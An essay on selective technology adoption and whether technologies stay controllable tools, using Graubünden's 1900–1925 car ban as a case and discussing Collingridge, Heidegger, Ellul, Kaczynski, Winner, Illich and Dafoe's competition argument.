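# Selective technology adoption and whether powerful technologies can remain controllable tools

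## What it means to choose a technology and keep it a tool

Selective technology adoption means judging each technology by a standard set in advance and deciding whether to accept, refuse, delay, limit or redesign it. It falls between adopting every useful invention and renouncing modern technology altogether. Its best-known practitioners are the Amish, a Christian community in North America who weigh each new device against the needs of their congregations. Governments do something similar when they license reactors or forbid human cloning. People who favour the practice usually also hope that whatever they accept will remain a tool under its users' control. Philosophers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner argued that modern technology escapes that control, and other critics argue that a society that refuses a powerful technology will fall behind its rivals.

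The history of the car in one Swiss canton helps to separate the questions. In August 1900 the government of Graubünden, a large and thinly populated canton in the Alps, banned cars from all its roads. Drivers who reached the border had to switch off the engine and have horses or oxen pull the car the rest of the way. The men of the canton voted nine times against any relaxation of the ban before 52 per cent of them lifted it in a tenth vote on 21 June 1925, according to Swissinfo's *The Swiss canton where cars had to be pulled by horses*.

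Graubünden then allowed cars, but with restrictions. According to *Graubünden's hairpin turn from car-free to four-wheel drive* (Steiner, 2025), the speed limits were 12 km/h in towns and villages and 40 km/h outside them, and the canton still banned vans and lorries from any valley that a train could reach. The canton had 136 registered passenger cars at the end of 1925. It now has about 126,000 for some 200,000 inhabitants, and Swissinfo calls the car "simply indispensable" for many people in the more remote areas.

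A society can refuse a technology, as Graubünden did with cars for a quarter of a century. It can also set the terms on which it accepts one, as Graubünden later did with speed limits that its police enforced strictly. Whether it can keep control of a technology it has accepted is harder to answer. Drivers in the canton control their own cars, but voters could not ban cars now, as their great-grandfathers did, without stranding many residents.

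### Ways of choosing, and who chooses

Refusal is the plainest form of selective adoption, but a society can also delay or limit a technology. Uri, another Alpine canton, delayed cars. It closed its mountain roads to them in 1901, opened the Gotthard pass for a few hours a day in 1906, and dropped that restriction in 1917 (Landwehr, *Graubünden*, 2024). Other cantons limited car use. Some banned Sunday driving and some only capped speeds at 30 km/h, a patchwork that the Swiss National Museum's *The automobile in Switzerland* (2020) describes as a "horrific jumble".

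A strict enough limit on a technology amounts to refusing it. Early British law required three people to attend a road locomotive, one of them walking twenty yards in front, and limited its speed to two miles an hour in towns and four elsewhere. *How might Driver Licensing and Vehicle Registration evolve* (2022) quotes a witness who told the Royal Commission on Motor Cars in 1906 that a motor car could hardly comply with the rules of that earlier period.

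Redesign changes a technology but keeps it in use. In 1908 the British member of parliament Harold Cox asked whether every car might carry a sealed device that would cut the engine and apply the brake at the legal speed limit. The minister answered that the Royal Commission had considered the idea, and cited the engineering difficulties and the expense (Hansard, 1908). The remaining form is relinquishment, a deliberate decision to give up a technology or not to develop it. In 1897 Gaudenz Issler, a politician from Davos, bought the first car in Graubünden on condition that he could return it. He found the roads unfit for it and sent it back.

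Choosing a technology differs from mere reluctance because it involves applying a standard. The Graubünden decree had the beginnings of one. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *Urteil vom 1. Oktober 1920* (1920) quoted the decree's reason, that cars had endangered the mail coaches and other traffic and might cause real catastrophes. The canton could in principle also have used a standard of road safety to decide when to let cars in. The campaigns that followed covered a much wider range of issues, such as dust, the cost of roads and the arrogance of rich visitors.

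Issler's decision bound only Issler, and a person who refuses a car still breathes the dust from other people's. A community, such as a congregation or canton, can bind everyone on its own ground, including visitors, but its neighbours remain free to choose otherwise and may take some of its trade. A state can bind all its communities at once; Switzerland took authority over motor traffic in 1921 and passed a federal act in 1932. Nobody holds that kind of authority over the whole world, so a worldwide refusal needs either an agreement among states or a restraint that all of them happen to share. Success at one level is weak evidence about the next. Graubünden kept cars off its roads for 25 years while carmakers elsewhere went on building them.

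### Tools, agents and two ways of losing control

A tool, as the term is used here, is a technology whose users set its goals and can direct it, correct it and stop using it without more hardship than they can bear. A tool can still be dangerous, as a rifle is.

The British scholar David Collingridge developed terms for the last two of these in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain that he separated corrigibility, or how easily people can correct a particular error, from controllability, or how well, cheaply and quickly a society can redirect the whole course of a technology. His "control cost" is the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be mistaken. He expected it to be high where a technology comes in large units, takes long to build, ties up much capital or depends on specialised infrastructure.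 A single car has a low control cost because its owner can sell it, while a country's road system has a very high one. A technology can therefore be a tool for each individual user but much less of one for its users as a group.

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. In a driverless taxi, for example, the passenger names a destination, and the software chooses the lane, the speed and when to overtake. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) defines an artificial intelligence (AI) agent somewhat more narrowly, requiring that it also be able to learn. An agent can still be a tool. The taxi is a tool as long as its passengers and operators decide where it goes and can stop it.

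In takeover by action, people lose control because a system acts against the will of those meant to direct it, as the taxi would if it drove on after its operator had ordered it to stop. In takeover by dependence, people lose control, even if the technology obeys them, because they can no longer do without it or have rearranged their lives to suit it. *Locked into the car* (2018), from the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), lists some of the rearrangements that came with the car, including rural living, sedentary habits and the land given over to roads and parking. Steiner reports that the authorities in Graubünden responded to the traffic by building so many roads around the villages that the historian Simon Bundi calls Graubünden "the canton of bypasses".

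Collingridge described one way such dependence grows, and named it the hedging circle. Energy planners expect demand to rise and build extra power stations to be safe. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more, so demand rises as the planners forecast, and they build again. Alternatives such as smaller generators or more efficient buildings look worse with each round, even though nobody has lost control of a machine.

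The two kinds of takeover call for different precautions. The precautions against takeover by action are brakes, supervision and an off switch. An off switch is little help against dependence if nobody can do without the technology, so the precaution there is to keep alternatives available. Dependence is also harder to recognise, because difficulty in stopping does not by itself prove a loss of control. A good medicine is hard to give up too, because it works. A more telling sign is that people who would like to stop find that their alternatives, such as a shop within walking distance, have gone. Dependence also comes in degrees. Chur, the capital of Graubünden, has created car-free zones, although the canton as a whole could not give up the car.

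### Does technology shape society, or society technology?

How much room there is for these choices depends on what drives technical change. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Sally Wyatt, quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), splits this view into two claims. The first is that inventions arise from an internal technical logic, apart from social and political forces. The second is that technical change then causes social change. One can accept the second claim without the first. For example, perhaps marketing and politics put the petrol car on the road, and the car then reshaped towns.

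Hard technological determinism is the view that technology is a force wholly independent of social constraint. The soft version holds that technology drives social change but also responds to social pressure. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with an industrial capitalist.

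The rival view, the social construction of technology, holds that social groups decide which designs succeed and what they are for. *The social shaping of technology* (MacKenzie and Wajcman, 1999) collects studies of factories, households and weapons that challenge the assumption that people can welcome or protest against technical change but not fundamentally alter it. The car also gives this view some support. ACOLA attributes the petrol engine's success over its steam and electric rivals partly to mass production and to marketing that associated the machine with the values of the day. Children once played in city streets, and it took years of argument before most people thought of the streets as belonging to motor traffic.

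Social construction is the dominant view among specialists. In *Acting Upon Us*, Tudge and Schmitt (2026) write that their field has "conclusively rejected" determinism, though they concede that the public finds it a "sticky" belief. The rejection fits strong determinism better than weak determinism, which already accepts that society plays a part.

Part of the disagreement may be about scale. Brey (2003) observed that students of technology mostly work at the small and middle scale, while theorists of modernity study whole societies, and that the two are difficult to link. A historian who studied Graubünden between 1900 and 1925 would find hauliers, hoteliers, doctors and a railway company arguing about the car, and voters deciding whether to allow it. A historian who compared Europe in 1900 with Europe in 2000 would find cars everywhere and might treat the canton as a brief delay. Both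 would be right about what they studied. Competition could connect the two accounts, since each group may choose freely and still be at a disadvantage because its rivals chose differently.

Convergence on the car does not prove determinism, however. The voters of Graubünden may have changed their minds because motor buses turned out to be useful, which would still be a choice. Societies have also converged much less on the terms of use than on the car itself. *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the risk of dying on the road still varies by region and is lower where regulation is stronger, though wealth probably accounts for part of the difference. Determinists could therefore be roughly right about whether a society ends up with a technology but wrong about the terms on which it does.

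### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a society that is completely free to choose its technologies has to choose at a particular time. *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology* (2019) repeats the question Collingridge asked in his book, "can we control our technology". He identified a difficulty now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", because nobody knows enough about its effects. By the time the effects are plain, people, firms and other technologies have adjusted to it, and change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming". Collingridge called this later condition entrenchment.

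In 1905 an officer of the Automobile Club, a motorists' association, said dust was the main cause of feeling against cars (*Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts*, in the trade paper Commercial Motor, 1905). The next year a member of parliament raised Cheshire farmers' complaints about dust, and the minister passed similar complaints to the Royal Commission (Hansard, 1906). Asphalt solved the dust problem. People at the time knew that cars could kill, but they could not have foreseen some 1.28 million road deaths a year worldwide, or the obesity and heart disease that researchers now link to car use. By the time anyone could measure these harms, there were whole suburbs where living without a car was inconvenient.

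If the dilemma were a law of nature, selective adoption would be impossible, because every choice would come too early or too late. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, point out that such pessimism about control supports determinism. They also find that the dilemma rests on assumptions about timing, knowledge and who has the power to steer technology, and they doubt that these assumptions still fit the way research works. Collingridge himself did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. He advised keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions whose errors are discovered quickly and do little harm. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests two other ways to deal with the dilemma, making rules flexible enough to change as knowledge grows and trying early on to predict the futures a technology might bring.

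The record since 1980 is mixed. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that experience refutes the starkest form of the dilemma. Regulators do well when a technology is new but the way it does harm is familiar. They let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to clean up the exhaust, but they caught up because the chemistry of pollution was already well understood. They do worse when the harm depends on how people and institutions respond to the technology, or when the technology is a broad and ill-defined capability. Cars also made people dependent on driving, which is much closer to this intractable kind of problem. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) argues that Collingridge identified a problem of timing without explaining what causes the ignorance. Its explanation is that no single person or firm has the knowledge that responsible action would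 require.

### Questions to put to any case

A few plain questions let us compare choices about technology. Where people have accepted a technology, we can test whether it is a tool by asking who sets its goals, who can correct it, and what they would lose by stopping. Six more questions concern the choice itself, and we can try them out on the case of Graubünden.

The cantonal government decided on its own authority in 1900. From 1907 the decision lay with the voters, all of whom were men because women could not vote on cantonal matters until 1972.

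Graubünden gave up little at first by banning cars. Rich visitors drove them for pleasure on gravel roads, and many resorts thought their guests came for the quiet. But officials in Chur soon worried that the ban would put the canton at an economic disadvantage.

The canton had two substitutes, the horse and the Rhaetian Railway, where a substitute means another technology that supplies most of the same benefit at a similar cost. The railway had run since 1889, and the canton had invested heavily in it.

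Border posts enforced the ban by stopping cars, which were loud and hard to hide anyway. The government granted exemptions where it saw fit, and the federal court dismissed a challenge to the ban in 1920.

How long did it hold? Twenty-five years, longer than anywhere else in Europe.

Several pressures weakened the ban on cars. The First World War took away the horses, and lorries had to bring in food. Doctors demanded cars to reach patients in distant valleys. In 1919 the Swiss post's first motor bus began running between Reichenau and Flims and, by Landwehr's account, cut the journey by two hours and fifty minutes. The resorts, which had once valued the quiet, began to fear losing guests to places that allowed cars. The vote that ended the ban was still close, and it took place in June, when many of the farmers who opposed cars were on the high pastures with their cattle.

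## Philosophical arguments that technology cannot be kept a mere tool

In *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel by the English writer Samuel Butler, a traveller reaches an unknown country whose people distrust him because he carries a watch. Some five hundred years earlier, a learned treatise had convinced people there that machines would one day become their masters. The civil war that followed lasted years and was said to have halved the population. The winners wrecked the complicated machines, burned the engineers' workshops and the books on mechanics, and destroyed every invention of the preceding 271 years. They chose that cutoff after a long dispute over whether to spare a kind of mangle that washerwomen liked, which was recent enough to be destroyed.

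The Erewhonians were selective adopters in a sense, although they judged machines only by when they were invented. The treatise behind their decision is humorous but makes a serious argument, and twentieth-century philosophers later made several of the same points.

### Butler's Book of the Machines

Butler first tried out the idea in "Darwin among the Machines", an article that a Christchurch newspaper printed in June 1863. In the novel it becomes the "Book of the Machines", whose unnamed author argues that consciousness arose on an earth that once had no life, so nobody can rule out that it will arise again in machines. He adds that machines have changed more in a few centuries than animals did in millions of years. He fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different", not any existing machine. When some of his friends object that machines cannot reproduce,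 he answers that red clover also needs the bumble bee to reproduce, and that people play the same role for machines.

The treatise's author next argues that people depend on machines to survive. Without machines or any knowledge of mechanics, he writes, humanity would die out in six weeks. Losing steam power alone would bring anarchy, because it has allowed the population to grow. Meanwhile, "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". People do not resist because each step brings them better food and clothing at a lower price, and anyone who holds back falls behind competitors. He concludes that the country should destroy its recent machines at once, since delay will only increase the suffering this causes.

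The treatise's speculation about conscious machines suggests that they could take over by acting on their own. Its passages on steam and cheap clothing suggest that people could also lose control by coming to depend on machines, even if no machine ever had a purpose of its own. The best example of this dependence is the driver of a steam engine. He can stop the engine whenever he pleases, but "he can only please to do so at certain points", which other people have fixed for him. His wages and his employer's timetable determine whether he will stop it. Some writers on AI now fear a similar loss of control, which they call gradual disempowerment.

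Butler also supplied a reply, in which a second Erewhonian writer argues that machines are extra limbs and that man is a "machinate mammal". To this writer, a spade lengthens the forearm, a pocket-book holds part of the memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people may own at once. Butler took the reply seriously, since he had argued the same view in another newspaper article and said it led to a theory he later published in earnest.

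The reply that machines are extra limbs refutes the view that they are a rival species. It is a much weaker answer to the worry about dependence, since few things are harder to give up than a limb. The comparison also fits a train poorly, because its five hundred owners cannot steer it and most of them had no say in where the line runs. Unlike a spade, which extends the will of the person holding it, a railway extends the will of whoever runs it. The later arguments are mostly about technologies like the railway.

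### Heidegger and the view of technology as a neutral means

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger attacked the idea of the tool itself. Heidegger, in *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), starts from what he calls the instrumental definition, that technology is a means to human ends, and grants that it is correct. It is true even of a jet aircraft. His complaint is that a correct description can leave out what matters most. The argument runs roughly as follows:

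1. A technology is a means, but it also affects how the world appears to the people who use it.
2. Modern technology makes things appear as stock, ready for someone to order, store and use up.
3. People do not choose to see things this way, because they already see them so when they begin to choose.
4. Therefore people who try to master technology as a means stay within this way of seeing, however well they handle their machines.

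Heidegger calls the way of seeing things as stock "Enframing", and the stock itself "standing-reserve". His best-known example is the Rhine. An old wooden bridge joined the banks and left the river as it was, but a hydroelectric plant turns the river into a supplier of water pressure. People become stock too, as the phrase "human resources" suggests. A forester may walk the same path as his grandfather, but the lumber industry now commands his work, whether he knows it or not.

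Heidegger denied that Enframing is "a fate that compels", and he wrote the essay to prepare what he called a free relationship to technology. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) takes him to mean that people become free by learning to set technology aside at the right moments, and adds that scholars dispute whether Enframing leaves room for that. Plunkett (2024), in *Technology, Dwelling, and Nature as "Resource"*, reads the danger as one to self-knowledge, because modern technology keeps human beings from encountering their own essence. Heidegger offered "dwelling" as the alternative. He does not claim, on either reading, that a society cannot ban, slow or redesign a machine.

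The claim about how everything appears is the weak step. Many people who use electricity from the Rhine also walk beside it and find it beautiful. Heidegger foresaw this objection and answered that the river in the landscape is only an object for tour groups sent there by the vacation industry. But if he can redescribe every counterexample as ordering, it is hard to see what evidence could count against him. The essay is more persuasive as a warning about a habit of mind than as a universal claim about the modern age.

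Albert Borgmann, an American philosopher influenced by Heidegger, turned the warning into practical advice. In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), he distinguished things from devices. A wood stove is a thing. It gives warmth, but someone has to cut the wood and tend the fire, and the household gathers round it. Central heating is a device, because it supplies warmth without requiring skill or company and hides its machinery. Borgmann thought that modern life keeps replacing things with devices. He accepted the use of devices but asked people to protect "focal practices", such as cooking and eating together, making music or running, and to keep devices in a supporting role.

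Borgmann thus rejects the idea that technology is a neutral tool, but he thinks people can still choose how to live with it. A family can decide to eat at the table without a screen, and it can do so without waiting for a new age of being. His examples do idealize the past, since somebody had to carry the wood, and that person did not always get to enjoy the fire. They are also small in scale, and a family cannot determine how a country generates power by making choices at home.

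### Ellul and Kaczynski: a system nobody can take apart

The French sociologist and lay theologian Jacques Ellul did argue about whole countries. Ellul, in *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954), used the word "technique" for every rational method of getting a result with the greatest efficiency, including propaganda, policing and management as well as machines. His case against control has these parts:

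1. Once people can measure the results of competing methods, one method turns out to be the most efficient.
2. Individuals and nations that keep a less efficient method lose to those that drop it.
3. So efficiency, and not anyone's purpose, decides which methods survive.
4. Techniques also require one another, so nobody can remove or change one without changing the whole.
5. Therefore people cannot steer technique by moral or other outside standards. They can only take it as it is or go without.

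Ellul compared choosing between two methods to choosing between the numbers 3 and 4. Four is larger, and this is not a matter of personal opinion. A person who "chooses" the better method merely records a result, he argued, and a machine could do the same. In his account, techniques also require one another. Industrial machines drew workers into cities, and crowded cities made mass amusement necessary. Mass production needed planned distribution, which needed a stronger state, which needed propaganda to win people's consent.

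Ellul also rejected the argument that the harm lies in how a technology is used rather than in the technology itself. He wrote that a man can kill his neighbours with a car, but that this is a crime, not a use of the car. In his view, a technique is itself a way of using something, and there is only one right way to do it. If so, selective adoption can achieve very little. The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* likewise concludes that particular choices hardly matter, because each technique belongs to an ensemble, and that only a global change of values would help.

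Ellul's American translator, John Wilkinson, denied in his introduction to the book that Ellul was a determinist. On Wilkinson's reading, Ellul thought that things could have gone otherwise and that there are still ways out, but that nobody wants them. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, likewise calls it unjust and superficial to label him a doomsayer. These defences are fair to Ellul, but they are hard to reconcile with his statements that human beings are in no sense the agents of choice.

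The argument goes wrong in its comparison with 3 and 4. Methods, unlike numbers, can be ranked only after someone decides what to measure. A car may be the most efficient way to move one person from door to door, while a tram moves far more people along the same width of street. Ellul mentions similar cases, in which firms broke up large plants after concentrating them or gave up some output for steadier production, and he replies that they were still improving the method. Perhaps they were, but they had changed what they counted as an improvement, which is a human choice about ends.

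Societies also accept inefficiency on purpose. Ellul predicted that the police would have to watch everyone to be sure of catching criminals, and some states have gone far in that direction. Yet American federal courts have excluded evidence from unlawful searches since 1914 to protect privacy, even though some guilty people go free as a result. The claim that inefficient nations lose to efficient ones is harder to dismiss, but it is about rivalry between states and firms and does not depend on the nature of technique.

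Ted Kaczynski, a former assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley, also argued that nobody can take the system apart. He murdered three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995. Moen recounts in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that in 1995 Kaczynski sent two newspapers a manifesto and threatened more killings if it was not published. Nothing in the manifesto excuses his crimes, but they do not settle whether its reasoning is sound, and that reasoning deserves the same test as Ellul's.

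Kaczynski (1995), in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, described modern technology as "a unified system" whose parts all depend on each other, and inferred that society cannot drop the bad parts and keep the good. Medicine was his main example. It relies on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computing, and on expensive equipment that only a rich industrial society can supply. Put as an argument:

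1. Every good part of modern technology depends on other parts of the system.
2. If the good parts depend on the others, nobody can remove the bad parts and keep the good.
3. Therefore a society must accept the whole of modern technology or give up the whole.

Hospitals do depend on chemistry and electricity, as the first premise requires. The second premise is false, because dependence often runs in only one direction. Chemical weapons and medicines both need a chemical industry, but medicine does not need chemical weapons. Governments have removed bad parts from systems they kept. They phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and people still have refrigerators. They also phased out leaded petrol for road vehicles country by country, and Algeria was the last to stop selling it, in 2021. In both cases industry had a substitute available.

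The claim that technology's good and bad uses cannot be separated is partly right when both depend on the same knowledge. A method for altering a virus, for example, may help to make a vaccine and a weapon. A state can still try to restrict who uses the method and for what, though it may fail. Moen grants that Kaczynski raised some legitimate worries, but finds that Kaczynski's overall verdict rests on a standard he never argues for, by which technology counts as bad almost automatically.

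Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology who studied under the critical theorist Herbert Marcuse, gave the most useful answer to the idea of one best way. In *Questioning Technology* (1999) and earlier essays, he argued that several designs usually meet the technical requirements, and the people with a say choose among them according to their interests. Afterwards, the chosen design looks as if engineering alone had dictated it. One of his examples is the American steamboat boiler. Boiler explosions killed thousands of people over several decades while owners resisted regulation, until Congress imposed effective safety rules in 1852. From then on, engineers treated safety as part of what a boiler was and looked for efficiency within the new limits.

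Users can also change a technology without a law. Feenberg's example is Minitel, a small terminal that the French telephone authority gave to households in the 1980s so that they could look up information. Subscribers turned it into a way to message one another, often to flirt. Feenberg called this kind of influence democratic rationalisation and wanted to extend it. His cases refute the claim that people can only take a technique as it is. They do not show that redesign comes in time, and it came too late for many steamboat passengers. Nor do any of them involve giving a technology up, since even the steamboats stayed in use.

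### Winner and Illich: when the means set the ends

Feenberg's reply assumes that people know what they want from a technology and can press for it. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, doubted the assumption. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977) he described the ordinary idea of tool use as a straight line. A person has an end in mind, picks a suitable instrument, uses it, and judges the result by the original end. In large modern systems, he argued, this is the exception. He called the opposite process "reverse adaptation", which he defined as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". His argument comes to this:

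1. People control a technology as a tool only if their ends do not come from the technology itself.
2. Large technical systems are costly and interconnected, so the organisations that run them need to plan far ahead and cannot easily tolerate independent demands.
3. Those organisations therefore work to shape the markets, regulators and public purposes that should direct them.
4. Individuals, too, come to want what the systems provide, and to judge by the standards that the systems can measure.
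5. Therefore people do not fully control such systems as tools, even though human beings make every decision.

Winner gives several examples. Large firms escape market discipline by buying up their suppliers or tying customers to long contracts. Regulatory commissions come under the influence of the industries they regulate. After the Moon landings, NASA looked for new missions that would justify keeping its organisation together. Teachers faced with multiple-choice entrance examinations drilled their pupils for them and neglected writing because the examinations did not measure it, so a test meant to check on education began to determine what was taught.

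Winner argued that the relation between car and driver is often unlike what people expect when they think of the car as a tool. He did not claim that the car drives itself or that nobody is at the wheel, and he accepted that markets influence which inventions appear.

This argument is easier to test than Ellul's, and some of its claims turn out to be partly false. NASA did find new missions, but Congress cut its share of federal spending from more than 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent in 1975. A large organisation's wish to survive does not guarantee that voters will keep paying for it. New wants also do not always mean a loss of control. Someone who learns the piano acquires wants that only a piano can satisfy, but is not controlled by it. Reverse adaptation is a problem when people can no longer step back and ask whether they still want the thing. Winner evidently thought that they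 sometimes can, since in his later book, *The Whale and the Reactor*, he asked how people might limit technology to fit their sense of who they are.

The social critic Ivan Illich had already proposed where to draw such limits. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), he argued that a tool or institution may pass two thresholds, which he called watersheds. At the first it begins to do clear good, and at the second it has grown so far that it starts to defeat its own purpose and to "paralyze autonomous action", a phrase that Ill Will's *Illich as Revolutionary* examines. Illich used medicine as his model. He thought it reached the first watershed around 1913, when a patient first had a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a trained doctor, and that it had passed the second by the mid-1950s, because it was creating new illnesses and making people unable to cope without professionals.

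"Radical monopoly" comes after the second watershed. One type of product dominates so completely that people can no longer meet a need in any other way, whereas in an ordinary monopoly one brand dominates. Illich's example was Los Angeles, where car traffic had made it nearly impossible to get around on foot or by bicycle, regardless of how many people drove Fords or Chevrolets.

Illich agreed with Winner that good intentions are not enough. He called tools "convivial" if they leave people free to act for themselves and with one another, and the commentary *Tools for Conviviality: Argument, Insight, Influence* (2022) explains that users cannot make just any tool convivial by meaning well. But Illich blamed scale rather than technology itself, so he thought a society could set limits in advance and keep tools within them. In *Energy and Equity* (1974), he proposed limiting transport to a speed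 not much above a bicycle's.

Illich's thresholds are hard to locate in practice. American life expectancy was about 70 years in 1955, when, according to Illich, medicine had begun to defeat itself, and is now about 79. Medicine accounts for only part of the gain, and Illich cared about more than length of life. But a society that had frozen medicine at its second watershed would have gone without most vaccines against measles and most treatments for childhood leukaemia. Radical monopoly is the stronger idea, because anyone can check whether another way of meeting the need still exists.

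### The car as a test

Winner wrote that the desire to move about becomes the desire to possess a car. Whether this was inevitable depends on what made people dependent on cars.

Some of the car's effects on a society come from the technology itself. A car needs fuel, a hard surface and somewhere to park at both ends of every trip. A one-ton car moving at 50 km/h cannot safely share a street with playing children. In sparsely populated areas, cars are also better than the alternatives, which is why doctors in the Graubünden valleys asked for them. Laws did not create these facts, and any society that adopts the car widely will face them.

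Other parts grew out of many separate decisions that nobody coordinated. Once most customers drive, a grocer does better with a large shop and a car park at the edge of town. The small shops close, and people who had managed without a car now need one. This is how Illich's radical monopoly can form without anyone planning it or intending harm.

Much of the dependence on cars, though, came from law and town planning. The US Supreme Court upheld zoning in 1926, and many towns then banned shops and blocks of flats from residential districts, which put daily errands out of walking range. Local rules required developers to provide parking whether or not their customers wanted it. Los Angeles confined pedestrians to marked crossings in 1925. From 1956 the federal government paid 90 per cent of the cost of interstate highways and offered nothing comparable for trams. Legislators could have decided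 each of these matters differently without changing the car itself.

The Dutch town of Houten has the same cars as other places but depends on them less. Planners who enlarged it from the late 1970s let drivers reach every neighbourhood, but made them use a ring road to get from one to another, while cyclists can ride straight through the middle. Many residents own cars, but few need one to buy bread. Los Angeles could not quickly copy this, because Houten is small and flat and its planners had open land to build on. Still, Houten shows that much of the dependence on cars found elsewhere is not inherent in the car.

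Illich's calculation in *Energy and Equity* also counts against Ellul's single scale of efficiency. He calculated that a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year driving his car, looking after it and earning the money to pay for it, and covered 7,500 miles. That is less than five miles an hour, about the pace of a brisk walk or a slow jog. A critic could object to including the hours worked to pay for petrol, tolls, insurance, taxes and tickets, but engineering cannot settle whether those hours belong in the total.

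How hard it is to give up cars depends on who is giving them up. A person in an American suburb who sells their car saves a good deal of money but may lose their job and access to the supermarket and the doctor, with no new bus route to make up for it. A town can change its rules at almost no cost, as Buffalo, New York, did when it dropped its minimum parking requirements in 2017, but the full effect takes decades because buildings last so long. A whole country that wanted to do without private cars would have to rebuild suburbs, move shops and workplaces, and find other work for everyone who makes, sells and repairs cars. Doing this only as old buildings came up for replacement might keep the yearly cost tolerable, but most of the voters who approved the work would die before it was finished. The country would presumably keep its ambulances and farm lorries. Switching from petrol to electric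 cars is far easier and removes the exhaust, but people would still have to travel the same distances.

### Impossible or only costly

Of the thinkers discussed here, only Ellul and Kaczynski conclude that piecemeal control is impossible, and neither's argument succeeds. Kaczynski's fails because the good parts of technology can often exist without the bad ones. Ellul's depends on a single measure of efficiency that people do not share. But if rivals force such a measure on a society, as an enemy's army does, his conclusion could still be true of particular technologies.

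Heidegger's argument is instead about how people see the world. If he was right, a society could control every machine it owned and still see the world as a stock of resources. That would be a reason to want more than control, and Borgmann's account of focal practices is one attempt to say what else a society might want.

Winner, Illich and the half of Butler's treatise that deals with dependence show that controlling a technology requires sacrifices, which grow as people rebuild their lives around it. A technology counts as a tool only if its users can stop using it without unbearable hardship, so it can cease to be a tool even when stopping remains possible. By that test, the car is still a tool for most people in Houten but no longer for many in the suburbs of Los Angeles, even though they could physically stop driving.

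The other half of Butler's treatise could in principle support the claim that control is truly impossible. If a machine had purposes of its own and could prevent people from correcting it, no sacrifice would restore control. Butler had no evidence that any machine would develop these traits, and the treatise's fictional author admitted that he feared no existing machine. The example of the car doesn't help settle the question either, because cars have no purposes of their own.

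## The argument that competition forces adoption

Ellul held that nations which keep an inefficient method lose to those that drop it. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe developed a similar claim into a theory he named military–economic adaptationism. It holds that when some societies use a technology to become richer or stronger, the rest must adopt it too or lose land, wealth or power. Critics of determinism often say that technology merely opens a door, which people can decline to go through. Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at the AI company Google DeepMind, replied in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition "forces us through".

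### Dafoe's mechanism

Suppose ten small kingdoms learn of a better plough at the same time. Nine rulers reject it, perhaps because it puts labourers out of work, and one adopts it. That ruler's kingdom grows more grain, feeds more soldiers and buys more iron. After a generation or two, its neighbours have copied the plough, begun to pay tribute or disappeared. Every surviving kingdom now uses the plough, although nine of the ten rulers would have preferred to do without it.

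A government can foresee that it will fall behind without a technology and adopt it before suffering a defeat, much as an aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel instead of learning from crashes. Dafoe thinks this foresight is one reason why historians who study a single decision closely seldom notice the role of competition.

The mechanism works only if the technology gives its users an advantage in wealth or war, at least one society adopts it, and the users can put pressure on the holdouts. It also takes time. Dafoe's main historical case is Tokugawa Japan, where the sea kept foreign powers at a distance until American steamships arrived in 1853. Graubünden could keep cars out for 25 years partly because no other canton was going to invade it, and the loss of hotel guests took time to do damage.

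People also remain free to decide whatever has little effect on wealth or power. Dafoe describes layers of selection, with individual psychology and culture at the bottom, economic and military competition above them, and the natural environment at the top, since a society can beat all its rivals and still exhaust its soil. A choice made at a lower layer lasts until it becomes too great a disadvantage at a higher one. He takes an example from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electricity. British towns long ran their own small power stations, which suited a tradition of local self-government, until the cost became excessive and the country turned to a national grid. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament had already set up the board that built the grid by 1926. Economic pressure therefore seems to explain the decision better than a military emergency, although power shortages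 in the First World War had strengthened the case for a grid.

The theory has some statistical support. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, compared how quickly countries took up twenty technologies between 1820 and 2009. Adoption was faster when several states were closely matched in power than when a few dominated, as one would expect if leaders adopt technology to avoid attack or coercion. But faster adoption does not show that states were forced to adopt, and some countries in any such data adopt late and survive.

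New technologies can also take a long time to produce a military advantage. *Engines of power*, which Dafoe wrote with Jeffrey Ding, found that electricity took many decades to spread through the armed forces' branches, and that militaries depended on civilian engineers and industry to make full use of it. A state that delayed adopting electric lighting for a few years did not lose a war because of it. Conquest has also become rarer. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he thinks the fear of losing ground to an adversary still motivates governments.

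The theory can also become circular. If historians call a technology advantageous only because its users survived, then advantageous technologies win by definition. To test the theory, they need to measure the advantage separately, for example by crop yields or the range of a gun, and then check whether the holdouts lost.

### Will somebody always build it?

Dafoe's mechanism explains why a technology spreads once somebody has it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the earlier question of whether anybody will eventually obtain it. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed what he called the technological completion conjecture, which states that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

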